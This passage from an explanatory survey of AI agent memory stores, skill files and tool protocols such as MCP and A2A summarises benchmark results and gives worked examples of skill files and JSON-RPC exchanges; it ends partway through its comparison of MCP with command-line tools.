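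Part of this gap may come from the set-up. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave Mem0 and Zep text in pieces of 4,096 tokens throughout, but used pieces of 512 for BM25 on several tasks, and their experiments show that smaller pieces help a search find details. The models are also old. Switching to GPT-5-mini, with a larger window and no memory system, raised the average to 60.6%, a bigger gain than any of the memory systems produced.

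Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* that the best choice depends on the kind of history. They compared three approaches: giving the model the whole history, using one of several memory systems, and using DCI-Lite, a simple harness in which the model searches raw text with grep and reads what it finds. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent. The first three columns measure question answering, and the last measures success at simulated household tasks.

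| Method | Personal chats (LoCoMo) | 9,811 passages (HotpotQA) | Logs of web agents (AMA-Bench) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 61.5 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| DCI-Lite (file search) | 45.0 | 87.5 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| HippoRAG (graph) | 58.0 | 83.5 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| LightMem (several stores) | 62.0 | 78.5 | 25.3 | 43.3 |
| Mem-T (trained retrieval) | 66.5 | 63.5 | 32.1 | 38.3 |

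The chats were short enough to fit into the window, and simply reading them worked better than file search. File search did much better than the context baseline on the HotpotQA passages, which did not fit. On web-agent logs, every memory system in the table did worse than both simple methods. DCI-Lite had the best average rank across all the tests, with the whole history close behind. Chen and colleagues then built AutoMEM, which adds an index to file search. It scored 67.3% on the chats and had a better average rank than either simple method.

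*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses histories too long to load in full. Its 451 questions are about websites an agent has used before, and the records of the agent's earlier runs total about 25 million tokens in the small version and 115 million in the medium one. A question might be about a quirk of a particular form, and some answers appear only in records of failed runs. Each memory system gathers evidence, and the same small model then answers from it. With no memory, that model got 1.3% right.

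Basic vector search raised the average over both versions to about 40%, and a more elaborate search system designed by the researchers reached 57.8%. An ordinary Codex agent that searched the records as files reached 69.3%. The same agent reached 72.5% when given instructions, summaries of the files and a helper script.

These results are strong evidence for giving an agent access to its past, but weaker evidence for choosing files over vector search. The coding agents gathered evidence with GPT-5.4-mini, while the elaborate search system used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so the model may account for some of the difference. Codex also took about three minutes per question, compared with 26 seconds for the elaborate system and a fraction of a second for basic vector search.

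In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with vector search while keeping the model fixed. On 116 questions from LongMemEval, grep won by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and harness when the results went straight into the context. When the harness saved the results to a file that the model had to open, vector search won in five of the ten. Sen and colleagues suggest that grep does well on these questions because many answers are exact dates, numbers or names. One harness also put 15 vector search results into every prompt at the start, so its "grep" runs used vector search too.

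Repeated searching can use many tokens. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent using grep ranked relevant memories better than vector search did on LoCoMo, with help from a much larger model. The agent averaged about 80,000 tokens on each simple question and 209,000 on questions that required several facts. Chen and colleagues put a LoCoMo history at around 26,000 tokens, so loading the whole conversation would often have used fewer tokens.

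### How memories mislead an agent

Most of these tests consist of questions about the past. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) instead tests whether agents act correctly on what they have stored. Its benchmark, MERIT, has tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. For instance, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay it in a later session without being told the amount again. In the hardest tasks, the value changes before the agent has to use it.

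With GPT-4.1 mini, agents that had the full transcripts succeeded on 95% to 100% of these hardest tasks, depending on the field. Agents using vector search succeeded on only 35% to 70%, because it returned old and new values together without marking which were current. Agents using stores that replaced old facts reached 75% to 100%. Combining vector search with such a store worked worse than the store alone, because the search brought back outdated values. Each percentage comes from only about 20 tasks. When Mishra and Mishra repeated the test with other models and random seeds, the results for vector search varied widely, while those for stores that replaced old values stayed at 70% or above.

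This seems to conflict with Mem0's decision to stop overwriting facts. But a refund agent needs only the latest amount, while an assistant answering questions about someone's life may need earlier values too. Storing every version with its date and marking the latest would work for both, as long as the search returns the mark with the fact.

Contradictions are even harder to handle when an answer combines several facts. Hu and colleagues gave agents long, numbered lists of facts in which later facts replaced earlier ones, and told them to prefer higher numbers. On questions that linked several facts, no system in their main comparison got more than 28% right. Length was a large part of the problem. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% on a 6,000-token list but 14% on a 32,000-token one.

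Summaries can lose details that a later task needs. Chen and colleagues checked whether each system's store still contained the answers to 60 questions about agents' logs. HippoRAG's graph of entities and their relations had lost the order of the agent's actions and kept only 10% of the answers. PlugMem, which also stores the raw log, kept 98%. But PlugMem scored only 16.7% on the web logs, because its search returned a short note and the model had no way to retrieve the underlying record.

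Summaries can work well. When Mishra and Mishra replaced a program that cut transcripts short with a model that rewrote its summary after every session, success on the hardest tasks rose from 0–15% to 70–100%. Rewriting the summary each time tended to keep the latest value. How the summary was written therefore mattered as much as the choice between a summary and a search.

Irrelevant text does harm as well. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about digital models of buildings. With all of the user's earlier messages in the prompt, memory accuracy was 95.1%. Adding the assistant's messages made the results worse, because those messages buried or contradicted lasting facts about the project. An attacker can also plant false records.

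An agent may fail to use a correct record even when it is in the prompt. In MERIT's hardest tasks, vector search returned the current value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. In some of the other 25 cases, the agent may have wrongly chosen an old value over the new one. The automatic check also missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format, so the true failure rate is probably somewhat lower. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can answer a question about the user's pollen allergy but ignores the allergy when planning a spring outing. Tests that only ask for the fact would count this as a success.

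### When a memory store helps

Memory clearly helps an agent when it needs a fact that exists nowhere else. In MERIT, agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier session. Mishra and Mishra designed those tasks so that no other source contained the answer, and the result therefore doesn't show how often real work requires such a fact. A coding agent, for example, can often recover what it needs from the code itself.

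If the whole history fits into the context window, loading it is hard to beat on accuracy. Cost is a better reason for a separate store. In MERIT's simplest customer-support tasks, replaying all earlier sessions cost $0.00126 per session, using a fact store cost $0.00066, and using no memory cost $0.00046. The fact store solved every one of these tasks that needed memory, so replay could not have solved more. On support tasks that combined several facts, the fact store solved 80% and replay solved 60%.

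An index takes computing power to build, so it saves computing power overall only if the agent uses it often enough. In tests on agents' logs, Chen and colleagues found that LightMem had used less in total than file search after about two questions on the same history, and HippoRAG after about 32. Indexes improved accuracy mainly when a question required combining several records, as 61% of the LoCoMo questions did. On HotpotQA, 18% of questions required this, and file search did better.

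Memory helped least with the household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent, which used the small model Qwen2.5-7B, won 28 of 60 games without a memory system, and no memory system improved on that. The systems' notes described what had happened in particular games and rarely contained a method that would work in the next one. When Chen and colleagues distilled a single sheet of rules from expert games and put it into the prompt, the agent won 43. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, that sheet is a skill. In the remaining 17 games, the right move depended on details that the rules could not list in advance, such as which cupboards were open.

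## Skills: written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them

A skill is a written procedure for one type of task. A basic example is the sheet of rules that raised an agent's wins from 28 to 43 out of 60 household games. Every major harness now supports skills, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for them. A good skill can turn a task that agents almost always fail into one they usually solve. General advice about a project has much less effect, and skills that models write for themselves can make results worse.

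### The three parts of a skill

Zhou and colleagues divide a skill into three parts. The steps set out what to do, in what order and when to stop. The rules for choosing guide decisions along the way, such as which fix to try first or how much evidence is enough. The limits define what counts as acceptable, for example by requiring tests or putting some files out of bounds. An agent with only the steps may get stuck when something unexpected happens, or finish the job in a way its users would reject.

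A skill differs from a tool, which performs one operation, and from a memory, which records what happened. An instruction in a user's prompt can use the same words as a skill, but it applies to one request, while a skill stays in a file with a description of the tasks it is for. Once the harness loads a skill, its text becomes part of the prompt like any other text.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, defines a skill more formally as *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*). *C* tests whether the skill applies to the current situation and goal. *π* selects the next action from what the agent has observed and done so far. *T* determines when the skill has finished, and *R* gives the name, inputs and outputs through which an agent or another skill can call it. A stock piece of prompt text is not a skill under this definition, because it has no *C*, *T* or *R*. The definition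 is wider than Zhou and colleagues' in one respect, since *π* can be a neural network trained on past runs, in which case the skill is in the weights and nobody can read it.

### A skill file in use

The most common format comes from Anthropic, which introduced it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard two months later. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. This invented example is for the website with the like button:

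```
---
name: database-change
description: Changes the structure of the site's database.
  Use when a task adds, renames or removes a table or column.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(git:*)
---
Steps
1. Start the test database with scripts/start_test_db.sh.
2. Write the change as a new file in the migrations folder.
3. Run scripts/check_migration.py on the new file.
4. Run all the tests. Stop when they pass.

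Choices
- If the table has over a million rows, read
  references/large-tables.md before step 2.
- If the check fails twice for the same reason, ask the user.

Limits
- Never edit a migration that has already run on the live site.
- Never delete a column that the live site still uses.
```

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only a name and a description. The name must match the folder's name, and the description can have up to 1,024 characters. Authors can organise the text below the second row of dashes as they like.

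When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. Suppose the user asks for a new column that records when each like was made. The request matches one skill's description, so the model calls a tool to read that skill's SKILL.md, and the harness adds the file's text to the context. If the reactions table has three million rows, the model then reads the guide to large tables in the same way.

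The model carries out the steps through ordinary tool calls, such as a shell command for step 1. When it runs the checking script, only the output enters the context. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms, whose script extracts the fields without loading either the script or the PDF into the context. Code also does the same thing every time, whereas a model might read the form differently on another run.

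The limits at the end of the file are only cues, and the checking script is a constraint only if the harness enforces it. The allowed-tools field approves tools in advance rather than restricting them. Here, it lets the agent read files and use Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The field is experimental, and some harnesses may ignore it.

### Staged loading

Loading descriptions first and full instructions later is called staged loading, or progressive disclosure. Agent Skills estimates about 100 tokens for each name and description and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the instructions. For an agent with 50 skills of the maximum recommended length:

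- all the descriptions take 50 × 100 = 5,000 tokens
- all the full guides take 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 tokens
- all the descriptions and one full guide take 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 tokens, or 4% of the cost of loading every guide

A harness that sends the whole history with every call resends these tokens. Over 40 calls, the full guides would use ten million tokens, compared with at most 400,000 for the descriptions and one guide.

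Most skills are shorter than this. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the median SKILL.md in a sample of about 767,000 public skills had about 1,200 tokens. Fifty skills of that size would take 60,000 tokens in full, or 6,200 with staged loading, which is still a saving of about 90%.

The same approach can divide one long job into stages. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that runs scientific simulations. Its prompt always contains an index of skills, but the agent reads the instructions for each stage only when it reaches that stage.

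Even with staged loading, the number of skills an agent can use is limited, because their descriptions also take up room. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, whose descriptions would need around 200 million tokens. An agent must therefore either use a much smaller installed library or search a larger one. Either way, it chooses a skill based on a sentence or two, so a vague description such as "Helps with PDFs" may cause it to miss the right one.

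### Where skills come from

People write most of the skills in use today. When an agent keeps making the same mistake, an engineer can add a step or a limit to the skill file, and every later run can use the correction. Public marketplaces also distribute skills, and some of these skills are malicious.

Developers can also distil skills from past runs, as Chen and colleagues did for the household games. Zhou and colleagues' method, Skill Set Optimization, extracts reusable procedures from the parts of past runs that earned high rewards. Anthropic suggests a simpler approach, in which the user asks Claude during a task to save what has worked and any common mistakes as a skill.

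An agent can discover skills by exploring. The best-known early example is Voyager, a 2023 system that played the building game Minecraft. It set itself increasingly difficult tasks and wrote a JavaScript function for each one. The game ran the function, and Voyager used the result to correct its code and check whether it had succeeded. It saved the functions that worked in a library, each with a description in plain English. When Voyager got a new task, it searched the library for descriptions with similar meanings and reused the functions it found.

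An agent or a developer can combine existing skills. A skill for writing a data report might call others for cleaning the data, analysing it and drawing charts. If the combination works repeatedly, it can become a skill of its own. Jiang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when agents build new skills from old ones, so each new one needs testing before it enters the library.

### SkillsBench

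SkillsBench contains 87 tasks from eight fields, and all but six would take a human specialist at least an hour. Contributors wrote the skills independently of the tasks, and automatic checks rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Task instructions did not mention the skills, so the agent had to notice them. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with skills and three times without on each of 18 combinations of model and harness, 9,396 runs in total.

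The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gains also varied widely by field:

| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
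| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues' explanation is that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often the procedures appeared in that data. Natural science had one of the highest scores without skills and still gained the most, so room for improvement does not explain the differences between fields. Some fields have very few tasks, so their order in the table may be partly due to chance.

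The average gain probably overstates what developers can expect. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference, and they gave the agent skills chosen for each task. In everyday use, an agent has to choose from whatever is installed. *SkillBuffBench* will test that situation, but only its design has been published so far. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because the tasks in SkillsBench have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

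Compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, but the most comprehensive skills raised them by only 0.7. Pass rates rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. The extra text may not be the only cause of the smaller gain, because tasks that call for four or more skills may also be harder in other ways.

In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task, and its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. With the contributors' skills, the same three combinations gained 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task. Other skills presented incorrect guidance as fact. Jiang and colleagues report that an earlier version of the benchmark found an average loss of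 only 1.3 points. The size of the harm therefore seems to depend on the set-up. Jiang and colleagues contrast these results with those of Voyager, which tested each function in the game before adding it to the library.

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with the contributors' skills. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a count of harmed tasks can be misleading. If a skill had no effect and an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task, about 34% of tasks would still appear to get worse with three runs per task in each condition. But Li and colleagues found some plausible causes for the lower pass rates when they compared records of the runs. For instance, some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method or replaced a better one that the model would have used.

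### Context files

Many software projects keep a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. It typically contains an overview of the code, instructions for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. Zhou and colleagues count these files among the skills that people write, although the agent receives them whether or not it needs them.

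In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted each task once per condition.

With model-written files, the agents' average pass rate fell by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points on the new tasks. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. Model-written files increased the cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files by up to 19%. The extra cost may depend on the set-up, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which such files made Codex agents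 more efficient.

The study could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points, though it would probably have detected one as large as the 11.6 points SkillsBench reported for software engineering. The new tasks provided 4 × 138 = 552 runs per condition, so the standard error of a difference in pass rates is at most √(2 × 0.25 / 552), or about three points, if the runs are independent.

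The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which made the work more expensive. But the overviews did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps, perhaps because an agent can easily list and search a project's folders itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the project does not already document elsewhere. Models are trained on a lot of Python, so the results may not apply to less common programming languages.

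### Procedures with a check after every step

*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) combines written procedures with much stricter control. Its system, ProcLLM, divides a job such as booking a trip into smaller tasks, including choosing an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. The harness gives the model one task at a time and moves on only after a separate model call confirms that the task is complete.

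With the procedure, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b chose a correct outbound flight in 81.4% of 43 travel problems, up from none without it. It got both flights and the hotel right in 39.5%, also up from none. On harder versions of a block-stacking puzzle, the procedure raised the model's success rate from under 5% to about 70%. A 20-billion-weight model with the procedure did better on these puzzles than the 120-billion-weight model without it.

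The agent also did better with procedures written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, than with none, although these were less consistent than procedures written by people. This result differs from the one for self-written skills in SkillsBench, but the set-up was also different. Gemini wrote one procedure for a whole class of problems from the problem's specification and two examples, so the agent did not have to write instructions before every task.

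These gains cannot be credited to the written procedure alone, because the harness also tracked progress and checked each step, which an ordinary skill file does not make it do.

### New ability or a reminder

A skill might give a model something it lacks, or only remind it to use what it already has. If most skills are reminders, a short instruction or a few extra attempts might work just as well, and better models may soon not need such skills.

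Some evidence suggests that a procedure can help by reminding an agent to do something it already knows how to do. Without a procedure, gpt-oss-120b often read the request, then the specification, then the request again, until it ran out of steps. Hsiao and colleagues reduced this problem in the block puzzle by adding to the goal that the agent should "have notes on the request and problem specification". The model could already take notes and only needed to be told to. Similarly, agents could use uv without being taught, but rarely did unless a context file mentioned it.

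Extra steps can sometimes replace extra knowledge. Zhang describes an experiment in which added guidance helped web agents, but their advantage over an ordinary agent often disappeared when the ordinary agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and received shortened web pages. Even an unopened skill can affect the result, since its description is in the prompt. In another study that Zhang reviews, the agent failed some tasks with skills installed that it had completed without them, although it had not opened any of the skills. That study ran each task only once per condition, so some of these failures were probably chance.

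The largest gains in SkillsBench are harder to explain as the effect of reminders. On a task about detecting network intrusions, agents failed all 54 runs without skills and succeeded in 44 of 54 with them. On another, about managing a language model's saved calculations, successes rose from 1 to 51. Agents without skills would be unlikely to close gaps this large with a few more attempts.

Li and colleagues examined the skills behind the ten largest gains and found scripts with well-chosen default settings, details of unusual data sources and exact requirements for output files. Skills can supply information that was never in the model's training data, such as a file format. However, some of the information in these skills covered what the marking tests would require, which makes the agent more likely to pass but not necessarily better at detecting intrusions.

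The self-written skills provide weaker evidence that skills give a model new ability. If a reminder were enough, a model's own instructions should have helped at least a little. But the agents sometimes failed to open their skills or spent too much effort writing them, so the experiment did not cleanly test the instructions.

The effect therefore seems to depend on what a skill contains. Unfamiliar facts and tested scripts let an agent do things it could not do reliably before, while general good practice mostly changes which existing abilities the agent uses. SkillsBench cannot measure the size of each effect because it did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A fuller experiment would also test skill descriptions without their instructions, and an agent with no skills but the same token budget.

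### Stale skills and uneven transfer

Specific instructions can go out of date quickly. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a skill for booking flights on a website. "Fill in the departure field" may still work after a redesign, but an instruction to click an element with a particular internal name will fail if that name changes. Scripts can break in the same way when a program they call changes its interface. The most helpful skills in SkillsBench were full of details like these, so such skills may also need the most maintenance.

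Zhou and colleagues warn that after a skill's file is corrected, an agent in the middle of a session may keep following the old instructions if they remain in its context or in a saved summary. They acknowledge little direct evidence of this with skills. Agent Skills lets a skill's author record its version number and the software it needs, but requires neither.

Some models benefit far more than others from the same skill file. In the OpenHands harness, SkillsBench's skills raised the pass rate of GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, by 25.7 points and that of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by only 4.1. The benefit also depends on the harness. Skills added 18.2 points to Claude Opus 4.7's score in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, though it scored about the same in both without them.

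One reason is that models have different weaknesses. In Hsiao and colleagues' tests, the instruction to take notes helped gpt-oss-120b, but Nemotron usually took notes without it. Stronger models also don't necessarily write better instructions for weaker models than the weaker models write for themselves. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave two weaker models context files written by stronger ones, the pass rate was 2 points higher on SWE-bench than with the weaker models' own files, but 3 points lower on the new tasks.

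A skill written for an older model can also make a newer model perform worse by prescribing a worse method than the newer model would have chosen. Li and colleagues suggest that skill authors state when a skill does not apply, how much work it is likely to take and what simpler method to use instead. Developers would still need to rerun their tests, with and without the skill, whenever they change the model or the harness.

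## Protocols: fixed formats for dealing with tools and other agents

The coding agent may have to query another company's service to report how many likes a post has. A skill can specify when to look up the number, but the request must also be in a form the service accepts. A protocol sets that form in advance. Protocols save programmers a lot of integration work and make some permission checks easier, but tests so far do not show that they make agents reliably better at their tasks.

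### What a protocol takes off the model

According to Zhou and colleagues, a protocol handles the form of a call, the order of steps and permissions so that the model doesn't have to. They also include discovery, which means finding out which tools or other agents are available and how to reach them.

A protocol determines how an agent finds a tool and what a request to it looks like. It contains neither the tool's operation nor a skill's know-how, so the same format would work for a tool that counts likes and one that sends invoices.

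### An exchange in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. MCP versions are named by date, and the latest is 2026-07-28, according to Granados (2026). The announcement of that version reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this doesn't show how many users they have.

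An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that contacts servers. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests and replies as text with named fields. In this invented example, the client sends a request with the method `tools/list`, and the server's reply includes this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "count_likes",
  "description": "Counts the likes on one post since a given date.",
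  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "post_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "since": { "type": "string", "description": "yyyy-mm-dd" }
    },
    "required": ["post_id", "since"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists the inputs, their types and which of them the caller must supply. The harness copies the entry into the prompt. When the model outputs a call to the tool, the client turns it into a message to the server:

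```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "count_likes",
    "arguments": { "post_id": 318, "since": "2026-12-01" }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and some details about the client. The server runs its counting code and replies with the same id, so the client can match the answer to the request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
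  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "42 likes" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Now suppose the model supplies the word "latest" as the post's id. The server rejects the call before the counting code runs:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Invalid arguments: post_id: expected integer"
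    }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The harness adds the error text to the context, and the model can look up the right number and try again. A call to a tool that does not exist instead returns a protocol error with the code -32602. Under the official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients should pass the first kind of error to the model but need not pass on the second, which the model is less likely to fix.

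Earlier versions were unclear about how servers should report invalid inputs, and some servers reported them as protocol errors, which the model never received. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), which proposed the current rule, gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The coding program Cursor typically sent a departure date in 2024, which was already past, and repeated the same request three times without learning why it had failed. A schema can require a certain date format but not that the date be in the future, so the server has to check that and explain the problem in words. Such a check would not catch a valid request about the wrong post.

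MCP also supports calls that need more than one step. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, the server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to ask users for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol moved one job in the other direction, from the protocol to the model. It removed sessions, which had let a server link one call to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). For example, a shop's server now returns an identifier for a new basket, and the model has to include that identifier whenever it adds an item. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the model can pass a visible identifier from one tool to another.

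### Delegating work to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers requests from one agent to another. IBM's rival protocol merged into it in August 2025. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation that August. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller learns what the agent offers and how a task is progressing, but not which model, tools, memory or plan it uses.

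Suppose the website's owner wants the like button's label in twelve languages, and another company runs a translation agent. That agent publishes an Agent Card at a fixed place on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A short card, with the fields that Google Cloud's *AgentCard* lists, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Label translator",
  "description": "Translates short texts for websites.",
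  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "url": "https://translator.example/a2a"
  }],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "translate-labels",
    "name": "Translate labels",
    "description": "Translates button and menu text.",
    "tags": ["translation"]
  }]
}
```

The "skills" on a card are descriptions of services. The instructions for carrying them out stay with the translation agent.

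The calling agent uses the first interface on the card that it supports and sends its request. The translation agent can answer at once or create a task with its own id. The task's state determines what the caller can do:

| State of the task | What the caller can do |
|---|---|
| Submitted or working | Wait, or cancel the task |
| Input required or authentication required | Supply the missing information or credentials |
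| Completed, failed, cancelled or rejected | Use any results, and start a new task for further work |

If the translation agent needs to know whether the site addresses its readers formally, it sets the task's state to "input required" and asks. The caller's harness can recognise this from the state alone, so the model doesn't have to work out from prose whether the other agent has finished. If the caller tries to cancel a completed task, it gets a `TaskNotCancelableError`. But "completed" is the other agent's own report, so someone still has to check the translations.

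More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), but that number doesn't measure how much they use it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives examples of its use, such as Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which hands long jobs to agents inside other apps.

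Purchases require stricter records because the parties may later disagree about what the buyer authorised. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google Cloud and PayPal use with A2A, has separate records for the buyer's intent, the payment and the receipt. Another protocol, UCP, standardises product catalogues and checkout so an agent does not need a new integration for every shop.

### Tool descriptions in the context window

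An agent has to find out what a tool does before using it, and this takes up context. MCP does not specify how much of a server's tool list must go into the prompt, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out, but most clients load all of it. In developer discussions reviewed in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), users complained about prompts of around 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions.

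Tool results also take up space in the context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record in Salesforce. With direct tool calls, the transcript enters the context when the agent fetches it, and the model must output it all again to save it. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens.

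Anthropic's solution is to have the model call MCP tools by writing code. The harness presents each tool as a file. The model reads only the files it needs, then writes a short program that passes the transcript directly from one service to the other. Anthropic estimates that this reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. The estimate is for one favourable example, and a small task with three tools would save far fewer tokens. The harness also needs an isolated environment to run the model's code safely.

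Short tool descriptions save tokens but can leave out information the model needs. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. They used a model to score each description on six points, such as whether it stated the tool's purpose, its limits and the meaning of its inputs. They found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. The first figure is high partly because a description counted as defective if it fell short on any one of the six points.

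One of their examples is a tool for looking up share prices. Its description called for either a period or "start and end", but did not give the names or format of the two date inputs. When asked about one month, the model requested several years of prices. With inputs called `start_date` and `end_date`, both in the form yyyy-mm-dd, the model requested only the dates it needed.

When Hasan and colleagues had a model fill in everything missing from the descriptions, the median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67% and performance got worse in about one case in six. Removing the examples from the longer descriptions caused no significant loss, so developers can probably leave them out to save tokens.

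A description can also influence which tool the model picks. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), models chose among servers that did the same job. In 72% of cases, they chose a server whose description met the standard, compared with 20% expected by chance. A server's owner can therefore attract more calls by improving only the description, and an attacker can attract them with a false one.

### MCP compared with the command line

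Agents can also reach many services through command-line programs. For example, an agent that can run commands in a shell can open a pull request on GitHub with GitHub's program `gh`. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's proposal, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds that command-line programs and code libraries do the same jobs more effectively.

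The main argument for the command line is that models can already use it, because their training data contains decades of manuals, tutorials and scripts, while tool schemas are recent. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* that MCP places a description of every operation in the request, whereas the command line relies on knowledge in the model's weights. A model can also get instructions for an unfamiliar program by running it with `--help`.

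Alier Forment and colleagues compared the two methods across seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination. Each agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a given change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. The task did not require MCP, since Pi and Tau, two harnesses that do not support it, completed 19 of 20 runs across the main test and its repetitions.

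The results for token use were much less clear. In 13 cases, the same model in the same harness completed the task both ways. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. In the most extreme case, a model with 27 billion weights in the Codex harness used about 83,000 tokens with the command line and 2.4 million with MCP, over 108 tool calls. But when the researchers repeated identical runs, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and nine of the 13 differences between MCP and the command line were small enough to be explained by this variation. The choice of harness made a bigger and more consistent difference than the choice between MCP and the command line.

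Both methods failed in 3 of 19 runs in the main test and in 4 of 29 in the repetitions. The smallest model did not have the trouble with MCP that we would expect from the argument about training data. In two harnesses, it failed with the command line in the main test but succeeded with MCP.

The number of tokens MCP uses depends partly on how the harness uses it. GitHub's server offers 44 tools, and four of the harnesses sent all 44 descriptions with every request. The fifth, Hermes, sent only seven and fetched others when the model requested them. Its completed MCP runs used a median of 71,000 tokens, compared with 217,000 in the other four. Alier Forment and colleagues caution that Hermes differs from the others in many ways, so the shorter list may not be the only reason it used fewer tokens.

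GitHub is also an unusually good case for the command line, because `gh` is mature and models can use it well. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) isolated the effect of the format by giving six models the same actions both as MCP-style tools and as typed commands. The table shows how many points higher or lower each model scored with MCP than with typed commands.

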